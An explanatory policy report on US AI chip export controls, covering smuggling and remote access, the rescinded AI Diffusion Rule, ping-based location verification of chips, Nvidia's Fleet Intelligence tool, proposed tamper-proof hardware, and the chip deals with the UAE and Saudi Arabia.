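# Selling AI chips abroad in exchange for hardware safeguards, and what is lost if the safeguards fail

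## Why the United States controls AI chips and why it began to bargain over them

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports and enforces export rules, administers these controls. Since 2025 Washington has also considered, and in part made, a bargain in which it allows more chip exports and the buyer or chipmaker accepts checks on where the chips are and who holds them. The value of that bargain depends on how good the checks are and how much a rival could gain if one failed unnoticed.

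### AI chips and export licences

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models in data centres. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for drawing images and perform many simple calculations at once. The best known come from the American company Nvidia, which makes the H100, the H200 and the newer Blackwell series. The controls target AI chips, not the standard GPUs in gaming computers, according to AI Frontiers's *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

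A single AI chip has little strategic value, because training a large model takes thousands of them connected by a fast network and running together for weeks or months. Running the finished model for users also takes many chips. A developer with more chips can train larger models, try more ideas and serve more people. The Chinese developer DeepSeek claims to have 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, but AI Frontiers cited other estimates closer to 50,000.

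BIS explained why it worried about large clusters of chips in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). US officials expected improved models to help armed forces and intelligence services, make it easier for non-experts to produce chemical or biological weapons, support cyber attacks and assist mass surveillance. BIS also argued that AI in trustworthy hands could bring large benefits in health care, education and food production, which gave it a reason to let some users have chips while keeping them from others.

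Its main tool for telling these users apart is the export licence, which is government permission to ship a controlled product to a named buyer and place, often with conditions. The exporter applies, and BIS considers who will receive the chips and for what purpose before deciding. The rules still apply after delivery, so a buyer who wants to send the chips on to another country may need a licence too. BIS also claims authority over chips made abroad that depend on American technology, including those made by the Taiwanese firm TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's advanced chips.

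BIS lacks a dependable way to learn where chips are after they are exported, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers in May 2025. In practice, a licence depends largely on the buyer's promises and on what investigators happen to find out later.

### Diversion and remote access

The restricted users are the companies and governments that BIS wants to keep from getting advanced chips, mainly firms headquartered in China. They can obtain computing power in two ways.

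Diversion means moving a chip from its approved place or user to a prohibited one. Usually a distributor or shell company in a third country, such as Malaysia, imports the chips legally. Someone then relabels the chips and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described this route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nobody knows precisely how many chips are diverted. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 100,000 controlled GPUs into China in 2024, but its estimates ranged from tens of thousands to one million depending on the assumptions.

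Remote access means using chips over a network without possessing them, as a cloud customer does. It lets a restricted user rent time on chips that stay in the data centre to which they were lawfully exported. BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity does not ship anything to its customer, so the service itself fell outside the export rules, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In October 2023 BIS barred exports to third countries of advanced chips that were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but it did not state whether renting out the chips counted. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, partly because companies there built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

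BIS moved to close this gap only in November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre, or a linked group of them, that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. This measure is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000, and the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also gives a figure of about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

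A check on a chip's location can catch diversion but not remote access, which matters a great deal for the bargain. Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* gives the example of a large, legal cluster of Blackwell chips in Malaysia, whose owner could rent it to organisations Washington objects to. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites critics who describe a single chip in Singapore that might be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor; its location would be correct in either case.

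### The dilemma behind the bargain

Both routes become easier as more chips go abroad. If BIS permits only small sales to third countries, smugglers have fewer chips to buy there and data centres have less capacity to rent out. But the limits also restrict honest buyers, who make up most of the market, so chipmakers lose sales. The United States may also lose influence, since customers who choose a chip tend to take the software and services that go with it. A politician arguing against new export mandates in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) adds that customers who have invested in a competing system are much harder to win back.

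Selling freely, by contrast, increases the risk of diversion. Chips could be diverted from each new buyer in a third country, and BIS does not have the staff to visit them all. CSIS judged that the bureau lacked the scale, tools and reach to follow chips through supply chains that cross many countries.

The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted to keep advanced chips from adversaries and to sell American AI technology abroad, but they differed over how much of one aim to give up for the other. The Biden administration wrote the strictest worldwide limits, even though it wanted the world's AI to run on "American rails". The Trump administration threw those limits out.

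If BIS could check on chips after export and find out when a shipment had been diverted, it might safely approve sales that it would otherwise refuse. AI Frontiers raised this possibility in 2025 for the "swing states", countries on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. The argument works only if the checks provide a fair part of the protection that the limit on sales provided before. Otherwise, more chips leave the country and the risk of losing each one stays about the same.

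### From October 2022 to December 2026

The first controls, in October 2022, covered advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. The October 2023 rule widened them to cover purchases by Chinese firms through other countries. Harithas (2025), in a paper for CSIS, described the early system as a simple line around China and a handful of other countries.

In its last days, the Biden administration replaced that line with a worldwide system, the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS published it on 15 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The rule sorted buyers by country and by how much Washington trusted them. The limits below come from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

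| Buyer | Limit under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Buyers in 18 key allies and partners | None |
| Small orders, up to roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs | No licence, and no effect on the country's cap |
| Trusted company from a close ally, meeting security standards | 7% of its worldwide AI computing capacity for placement abroad, probably hundreds of thousands of chips |
| Trusted company from any other country not "of concern" | Up to 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years |
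| Other buyers outside the close allies | Up to 50,000 advanced GPUs per country, or 100,000 if its government signed an arrangement with Washington |
| Countries of concern, such as China | Continued controls, to keep them from training advanced AI systems on these chips |

The cap of 50,000 for a whole country was about the size of the higher estimate of DeepSeek's stock. The table also shows an early form of the bargain. A company could buy far more if it met security standards, and a government could double its country's cap by aligning its export controls with those of the United States. These conditions applied to the conduct of companies and governments, while the later debate focused more on the chips themselves.

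On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". BIS promised a replacement but did not produce one for eighteen months. It formally removed most of the old rule only on 19 November 2026. Until then, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

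In that same week of May 2025, President Trump travelled to the Gulf and announced AI agreements that tied large chip sales to security commitments. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May, and a companion bill followed in the House of Representatives on 15 May. The act would require exported advanced chips to have some means of showing where they are. So within days of dropping country caps, Washington had two substitutes to consider, one relying on the promises of governments and operators and the other on technical checks.

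The White House brought the two aims together in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It offered to export complete packages of American AI technology, including chips, to countries that joined "America's AI Alliance", and warned that failing to meet foreign demand would be an "unforced error" that sent those countries to rivals, as PYMNTS reported in *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025), expected the security conditions on such deals to resemble those of the Gulf agreements.

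On enforcement, the plan recommended that the Commerce Department, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips, to ensure that the chips were not in countries of concern. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement* (2025) quotes the wording. The recommendation gave the idea presidential backing but did not require chipmakers to do anything, and the plan did not address remote access.

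The administration then allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to Chinese customers case by case, which went well beyond selling to friendly third countries. By November 2026 BIS had tightened some controls again. Besides the new rule on remote access, it had begun requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a heightened risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

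Congress was meanwhile negotiating the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Lawmakers attach other legislation to it because it has passed every year for half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act. Anonymous sources told Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, that his was the last approval the measure needed. Two companion measures went in with it. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. When Eastland reported this, negotiators had not released the final text and Congress had not voted on it.

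### Safeguards and how they can fail

A safeguard is any check meant to show that exported chips remain where and with whom BIS approved them. The Chip Security Act calls it a "chip security mechanism". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which covers software, firmware (the low-level software that runs a device), hardware and physical measures. The physical measures include periodic audits at the buyer's site, so a safeguard need not be a feature of the chip.

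Suppose that BIS approves the sale of 10,000 chips to a data centre in a third country, on condition that each chip answers a message from a trusted server once a week and signs the answer with a secret key stored inside it. Someone at the data centre copies the keys of 2,000 chips, which would be difficult, and loads them into ordinary computers. The 2,000 chips are then moved to a restricted user, but the computers answer in their place, so BIS still receives 10,000 correct answers a week. This is an undetected failure, in which a safeguard no longer works but those who rely on it believe that it does.

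Exposure is the computing power that restricted users could obtain because a safeguard failed. It can be measured in chips, here 2,000, or in chip-years, which also account for time. If the trick goes unnoticed for eighteen months, the exposure is 2,000 × 1.5, or 3,000 chip-years. It is larger if the thieves could have done the same to the other 8,000 chips.

The false responses from the 2,000 chips give BIS a reason to approve the next shipment. If the chips had stopped responding, BIS would have had a reason to investigate and hold that shipment back. An undetected failure is worse under the bargain than under plain limits because the safeguard is part of the case for selling more.

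There are four main positions on the bargain. The Trump administration, in its Gulf agreements, accepted that the United States could sell large numbers of chips to trusted operators whose governments promise to protect the chips. Supporters of the Chip Security Act want the chips themselves to be checkable after export, and some would allow wider sales in return. Chipmakers and their trade associations argue that mandatory safeguards would deter foreign customers and might introduce new security weaknesses. Others would keep the most advanced chips out of China and limit sales to countries where diversion is likely, whatever safeguards the chips carry.

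## How a chip's location is checked from a distance

Because BIS cannot visit every buyer, the bargain needs a way to check a chip's location remotely. GPS receivers would not be suitable, according to AI Frontiers, because satellite signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, and an attacker can fake them to make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

Most proposals instead use the chip's existing network connection. In ping-based (or delay-based) location verification, a trusted server sends the chip a message, times the reply and calculates the greatest distance from which the chip could have answered that quickly. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and it is precise enough to help enforce export controls.

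### A timed question and a signed answer

The trusted server is a landmark server, a computer whose position its operator knows. The chip's part relies on chip attestation, its ability to prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Grunewald told Transformer that modern GPUs already have this ability. The check runs as follows:

1. The landmark generates a long random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
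2. The chip signs the number with its secret key. A digital signature is a calculation that only the holder of the key can do, but that anyone with a matching public key can check.
3. The landmark receives the signed reply and stops the clock.
4. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and converts the time on the clock into a distance.

The random number is new every time, so nobody can record a valid reply and play it back later. The signature stops other machines from answering in the chip's place. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Abu Dhabi to Shenzhen, in southern China, and leaves an ordinary computer behind in the data centre. The computer receives the landmark's message almost at once but cannot sign it, so it has to forward the message to Shenzhen and wait for the chip's answer. The measured reply time then includes the trip to Shenzhen and back.

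Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD write a firmware update and run landmarks in or near the main data-centre hubs. BIS would periodically ask exporters or owners to have their chips ping the nearest landmark. The paper also recommends a central registry that ties each chip to a particular place, because a distance is of little use without an approved location to compare it with. If BIS asked every week, a move could stay hidden for a week at most, because the chip would fail the next check.

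### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond through empty space and about 200 km through the glass of an optical fibre. The landmark's clock covers the trip to the chip and the trip back. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 200t kilometres in total, and the chip can be no more than half of that away:

distance ≤ (200 × t) / 2 = 100t kilometres

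A chip that responds to a landmark server in Abu Dhabi within 3 milliseconds is within about 300 km of it. Shenzhen is roughly 6,000 km from Abu Dhabi, so a reply from there would take at least 60 milliseconds, twenty times as long. Faster chips or better software would not shorten this minimum, because it is the time the signal takes to travel through the cable.

The figure of 200 km per millisecond applies to ordinary fibre. Hollow fibres, radio links and lasers between satellites carry signals through air or vacuum at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would assume a maximum distance of 150t kilometres instead of 100t. The table applies both limits to the Abu Dhabi landmark.

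| Reply time | Greatest distance over ordinary fibre | Greatest distance at nearly the speed of light | Does the reply rule out Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | Yes |
| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Yes |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | 7,500 km | Only if the signal went by ordinary fibre |
| 60 ms | 6,000 km | 9,000 km | No |

A single landmark gives a chip's maximum distance but not its direction. A circle of 300 km around Abu Dhabi includes part of the southern coast of Iran, which is under a US embargo. A chip smuggled there could pass a 3-millisecond test but not a 1-millisecond test, so for some sites the regulator needs a much tighter limit than it would need to rule out China.

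Tight limits are hard to meet because the measured time includes delays unrelated to distance. Suppose the landmark and the chip are 50 km apart. Through a straight fibre, the signal's round trip would take 0.5 milliseconds. Real cables take detours, and if this one is 80 km long, the trip takes 0.8 milliseconds. Network equipment adds perhaps 0.2 milliseconds, and the chip takes, say, another 1 millisecond to sign. The total is 2 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 200 km. Each further millisecond of processing or routing adds 100 km to that radius. If a chip took 60 milliseconds to sign, the landmark could not rule out Shenzhen even if the chip were right beside it.

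The landmark's operator can recover some of this precision. Congestion can only lengthen a reply, so the operator can repeat the ping many times and keep the fastest result. The operator can also subtract the time the chip needs to sign, but subtracting more than that would make the circle too small and could let a distant chip pass.

A second landmark also narrows the area where a chip could be. Suppose one landmark is 200 km west of a data centre and another is 200 km east of it, and a chip answers each in 2.5 milliseconds. Each reply puts the chip within 250 km of that landmark. The area within 250 km of both landmarks is a strip only about 100 km wide and 300 km long, so the chip must be there.

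Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a Tech Times report cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). By the formula above, that allows only about 0.3 milliseconds of unexplained delay, which leaves little room for detours or slow signing. Even at that accuracy, the check could not reliably tell two nearby data centres apart, or a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

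A cheat who slows a reply only makes the chip look farther away. Avellar and Grunewald rightly list this as a way to obscure a chip's location, but it helps the cheat only if the regulator lets inconclusive replies pass. They also warn that private fibre and fast connections could speed up a reply. These can remove detours, letting a chip reply from farther away than the regulator expected, but they cannot overcome the limits in the table. Faster connections are therefore a concern where a prohibited place is close to an approved one, and much less so between the Gulf and China.

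### What a pass takes for granted

The check limits how far away the device holding the secret key can be. If the key has stayed inside the chip, that device is the chip itself. If someone has copied the key, it may be an ordinary computer, as in the earlier example of the 2,000 diverted chips. A passed check is therefore only as reliable as the chip's protection of its key, which depends on how well the chip resists an owner who can physically tamper with it for as long as he likes.

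The check also depends on trustworthy landmarks, because an attacker who controls one can invent the reply times, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. They propose that chipmakers run the landmarks, so BIS would be relying on measurements by companies that profit from the sales. BIS could run some landmarks itself or appoint an outside auditor to do so, at some extra cost.

The chip must also have power and a network connection, so the method cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse. Smugglers who use shell companies divert chips at that stage. *A la caza del chip de IA* (El Español, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man whom they accuse of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China, using paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. Chips on such a route may never run at the approved site. BIS could use pings to detect the diversion only if it set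 a deadline for each new chip to report and then followed up on those that missed it.

Avellar and Grunewald describe two other ways to check chips without sending an inspector, neither of which needs a signed ping. In a random return request, BIS would pick serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. In the earlier example, someone has moved 2,000 of a data centre's 10,000 chips. If BIS asked for 20 chips at random, the chance that all 20 would still be on site is about 1% (0.8 to the power of 20). The burden on an honest owner would be small, since data centres already swap out faulty chips. One study they cite found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year among 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre. The deadline would have to be short, though, because a smuggler who still controlled the missing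 chips might fly one back from southern China within two days.

The other method is a live video tour. An auditor tells staff where to walk, which rack to open and what code to hold up to the camera, so the staff cannot play a recording. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as less effective than a visit because AI tools can now generate convincing video in real time. They give ping-based checks and on-site inspections the same high rating for effectiveness, but consider only the inspections invasive.

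### The H100 prototype and the cost estimates

Developers have already built a working version of the ping-based check for Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald call it rudimentary and give no figure for its accuracy. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) also cites the demonstration as a reason to adopt the method. The demonstration shows that chips already in use can answer signed pings without new hardware. It is much weaker evidence of how well the check would work across tens of thousands of chips in foreign data centres, where some owners might try to defeat it.

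The cost estimates are low, but they differ. Citing the earlier IAPS paper, Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and that a network of landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. In its own summary of that paper, however, IAPS says that a solution would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The estimates may differ because Avellar and Grunewald describe a full network, while the summary may describe a smaller system.

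Even the higher estimate is small compared with the value of the chips. At $12.5 million a year, a network serving 100,000 chips would cost $125 per chip per year, and at $2.5 million it would cost $25. These figures cover only the measuring equipment, not the people who would have to investigate when a chip failed to respond.

In September 2026 CSET published a comparison of ping-based checks and physical inspections, the two methods it considered best for verifying location. It concluded that pings were more cost-effective and that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections. Combining them makes sense because each method covers a weakness of the other. An inspector can detect that a chip's key has been copied by noticing that the chip is missing from the rack. Pings can expose a dummy server that might fool an inspector, because the dummy cannot sign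 them.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already sells chips that can answer a challenge. By December 2025 it had privately demonstrated a feature that uses this ability to estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to the broadcaster TRT World. The feature relies on the chips' confidential-computing functions, which protect data while the chip is working on it and let the chip prove what it is. TRT World reported that Nvidia expected to introduce the feature on Blackwell chips and was looking at ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

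Nvidia announced the product as optional software for data-centre operators to monitor the performance, temperature and power use of their GPUs, not as a smuggling control. The customer installs it, and each system sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia hosts. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* reported the company's assurance that the service only reads data and contains no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Yet Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could help against smuggling.

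The service, by then called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available on 11 May 2026 (Pinkston, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Fleet Intelligence for GPU Monitoring*). Nvidia's engineers described it as a broad maintenance tool that warns of failing parts and checks that every machine runs the same software. Nvidia also listed a firmware integrity check, which also helps with checking location, since altering firmware is one way an owner might interfere with a chip's responses.

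The tool was optional until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia says that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and will let these companies verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

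Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement, a list of the chips it covers or a total for its chips in use, so nobody outside the company can say what share the 100,000 represents. Voltgrid News pointed out that no outside party has checked that number. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reported that Nvidia also disclosed no penalty for cloud companies that refuse to comply. Until now, the chips under the tool have belonged to customers who chose to install it, and smugglers were unlikely to be among them. The new rule matters because it reaches companies that might not have volunteered, including those in Southeast Asia.

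The age of the chips may matter even more. According to Voltgrid News, Tech Times reported that Nvidia said only its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips support the attestation that Fleet Intelligence relies on. The H100 and H200 belong to the older Hopper generation. If the report is right, Fleet Intelligence cannot get a signed response from an H200, the chip that the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell to Chinese customers. The H100 prototype suggests that the obstacle is Nvidia's software, not the chip, but Nvidia would have to change the software.

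Fleet Intelligence also differs from Avellar and Grunewald's proposed scheme in who sees the results. In their scheme, BIS calls for pings at regular intervals. As Nvidia describes its tool, the cloud company holds the evidence and produces it at an audit. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will see any of the data between audits.

### What would need new hardware

Every version of the location check so far relies on the security that Nvidia built into its chips for commercial customers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the legislation, concedes that software and firmware checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof mechanisms designed into the chip, which would probably need significant further research. It argues that pings from existing chips would still deter smugglers, especially from large projects, which would require faking the locations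 of many thousands of chips. That is plausible if smugglers must break into each chip separately, but less so if they can use one flaw to break into all of them.

The most developed proposal for something stronger is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a separate guarantee processor that works alongside the AI chip and lets others verify claims about what the chip has done and will do. A secure enclosure surrounds the parts, and the device disables itself if it detects tampering. A thief who opened the device to copy the key used in location checks would therefore probably disable the chip.

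A processor of this kind could also support safeguards that a ping cannot. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could reliably report how much computation a job had used, which is relevant to remote access. It also discusses encrypted links that could limit how many chips work together, so that a smuggler could not join stolen chips into a cluster large enough to train an advanced model. A chip could also be made to run only while it holds a valid licence, so that the regulator could act on a failed check.

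None of this is ready. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on an August 2024 workshop with hardware-security specialists, list robust protection against tampering as an open challenge, especially when the attacker may be a state. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial designs would be good enough, because chipmakers cut back on security testing to release products before their rivals, and buyers cannot easily judge how secure the products are. They would prefer an open design reviewed by outside experts, and think the enclosure in particular may have to be new.

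Foreign buyers would also have to believe that the design allowed no hidden American access. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and that the device could lock if the processors' outputs differed. This would raise the cost, in their illustration from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip.

Factories would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart and test about one device in a thousand. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 100 compromised devices, it would be about 10%, so this sampling would protect better against large-scale sabotage than against a few compromised devices.

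Stronger hardware would not help with chips that Nvidia has already sold. A firmware update can change how an H100 or a Blackwell responds to a ping, but it cannot put a new physical enclosure around the chip's cryptographic key.

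## Selling to the Gulf on the strength of trusted operators and government promises

In 2025 and 2026 the United States allowed large shipments of AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia because it trusted the companies that would run them and the governments behind those companies. These are the largest sales Washington has agreed to under the bargain, and on their published terms they do not depend on location checks or anything else built into the chip.

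### The May 2025 agreement with the UAE

The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced their "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" on 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. Under the US Commerce Department's four-paragraph *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the United States would support a 1-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster. The project would meet "robust US security standards", and a joint working group would start within 30 days.

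The project centres on G42, an Abu Dhabi AI firm whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president. According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. Only American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) and approved cloud providers would have access to the computing power, which they could offer to customers across the region. The governments would also tighten "know-your-customer" checks, in which a provider verifies a customer's identity before serving it.

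The White House, quoted in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, added that the UAE had promised to bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States, including protections against diversion. The UAE would also invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

Neither Commerce Department document gives a number of chips. Freifeld's *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* attributes the figure of 500,000 a year to two anonymous sources, who described a preliminary agreement running at least through 2027 and possibly to 2030. G42 would get 20% of the chips, or 100,000 a year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would share the rest. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), which carried Bloomberg's reporting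 on the same negotiations, put G42's purchases over the life of the deal at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s. The two accounts are consistent if G42 bought 100,000 chips a year for three years and each chip was equivalent to three to five H100s.

The Biden administration's limit for a trusted company from a country such as the UAE was 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years. Bloomberg's estimate for G42, counted in H100s and spread over three years, would have been two or three times that rate.

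### Licences and deliveries up to May 2026

Exporters still needed licences, which came slowly and for much smaller amounts. Microsoft said it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. In September 2025 the Trump administration cleared the equivalent of 60,400 more. The new shipment was of Blackwell-generation GB300s, which are much faster than the older A100, so it contained far fewer than 60,400 processors. Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE* reported that Microsoft had not yet shipped them in November but expected to do so within months and to use them in its own data centres.

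Nvidia's first licence under the May agreement also left out G42. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, citing Bloomberg, reported that American companies would run all the chips, worth tens of billions of dollars. The approval came only after the UAE made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States, according to The New Arab's *US approves Nvidia AI chip exports to UAE*.

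On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. That many chips cost an estimated $1 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by KFGO. G42's allowance was about a third of its yearly share in the draft deal. Humain said the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so its approval covered about 6% of that.

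Less is public about the Saudi arrangement. The United States announced a $600 billion deal with Saudi Arabia in the same week as the UAE agreement, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. The November statement refers to a US-Saudi AI partnership but lists no Saudi security commitments beyond the conditions on Humain.

Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. G42 waited longer. On 8 May 2026, a year after the US and UAE governments announced their partnership, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the first batch of advanced chips had arrived, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). He did not say how many chips it contained. Just Security attributed the slow pace partly to concerns across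 the American bureaucracy, and cited reports that the Commerce Department had held out for progress on the UAE's investment pledges.

### The July 2026 rule

BIS then stopped requiring licences for the UAE's main buyers. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a Federal Register rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, lets exporters send advanced chips without a licence to Emirati government agencies, to G42 and its affiliate Core42, and to the American companies Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI and their subsidiaries. State-owned corporations, government contractors and other buyers in the UAE still need licences, although BIS promised to look favourably on applications involving the Emirati investment company MGX. The rule does not limit the number of chips.

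The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. That condition may do little to limit remote access, because under BIS's long-standing view of cloud services, a customer who only rents computing power would probably not count as an end user. Still, approval does not override BIS's separate licence requirements for prohibited uses and users, so the November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies probably applies to G42's suppliers too.

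The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. They must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define that term. According to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, Emirati officials have indicated that American investors would own most of G42.

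The rule also moved the UAE into a favoured group of countries that includes NATO members and other allies. The UAE is the only member of the group outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which supplier countries coordinate their controls, as Freifeld (2026) noted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. Saudi Arabia is not in the group, and the rule does not benefit Humain.

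| Date | Buyer | Volume | What is known of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | In the country |
| May 2025 (draft, from anonymous sources) | G42 20%, American companies 80% | 500,000 top chips a year | No official document gives this figure |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s, as GB300s | Not yet shipped in November 2025 |
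| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | First batch by May 2026, size undisclosed |
| November 2025 | Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s | At least some Blackwell chips in December 2025 |
| July 2026 | Emirati agencies, G42, Core42, eight American companies | No limit | G42 and Core42 approved until 6 April 2027 |

### What the published conditions cover

The published conditions mostly concern who runs the chips. None of them requires a chip to prove where it is.

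| Deal | On-chip checks | Physical security | Operator control | Reporting | Government promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE agreement, May 2025 | None published | "Robust US security standards", no details | American companies help run the campus; customer checks | Joint working group | Closer security rules, no diversion, matching investment |
| Microsoft's licences | None published | "Stringent" safeguards, no details | Microsoft runs the chips in its own data centres | None published | The UAE agreement, for the 2025 licences |
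| G42, November 2025 | None published | "Rigorous" requirements, no details | G42's own secure environment | Required, no details; BIS monitors | The UAE agreement |
| Humain, November 2025 | None published | "Rigorous" requirements, no details | None published | Required, no details; BIS monitors | US-Saudi partnership, no security terms in the statement |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | None | None | Approved list of recipients and end users | None specific to chips | The UAE's commitment to its own export controls |

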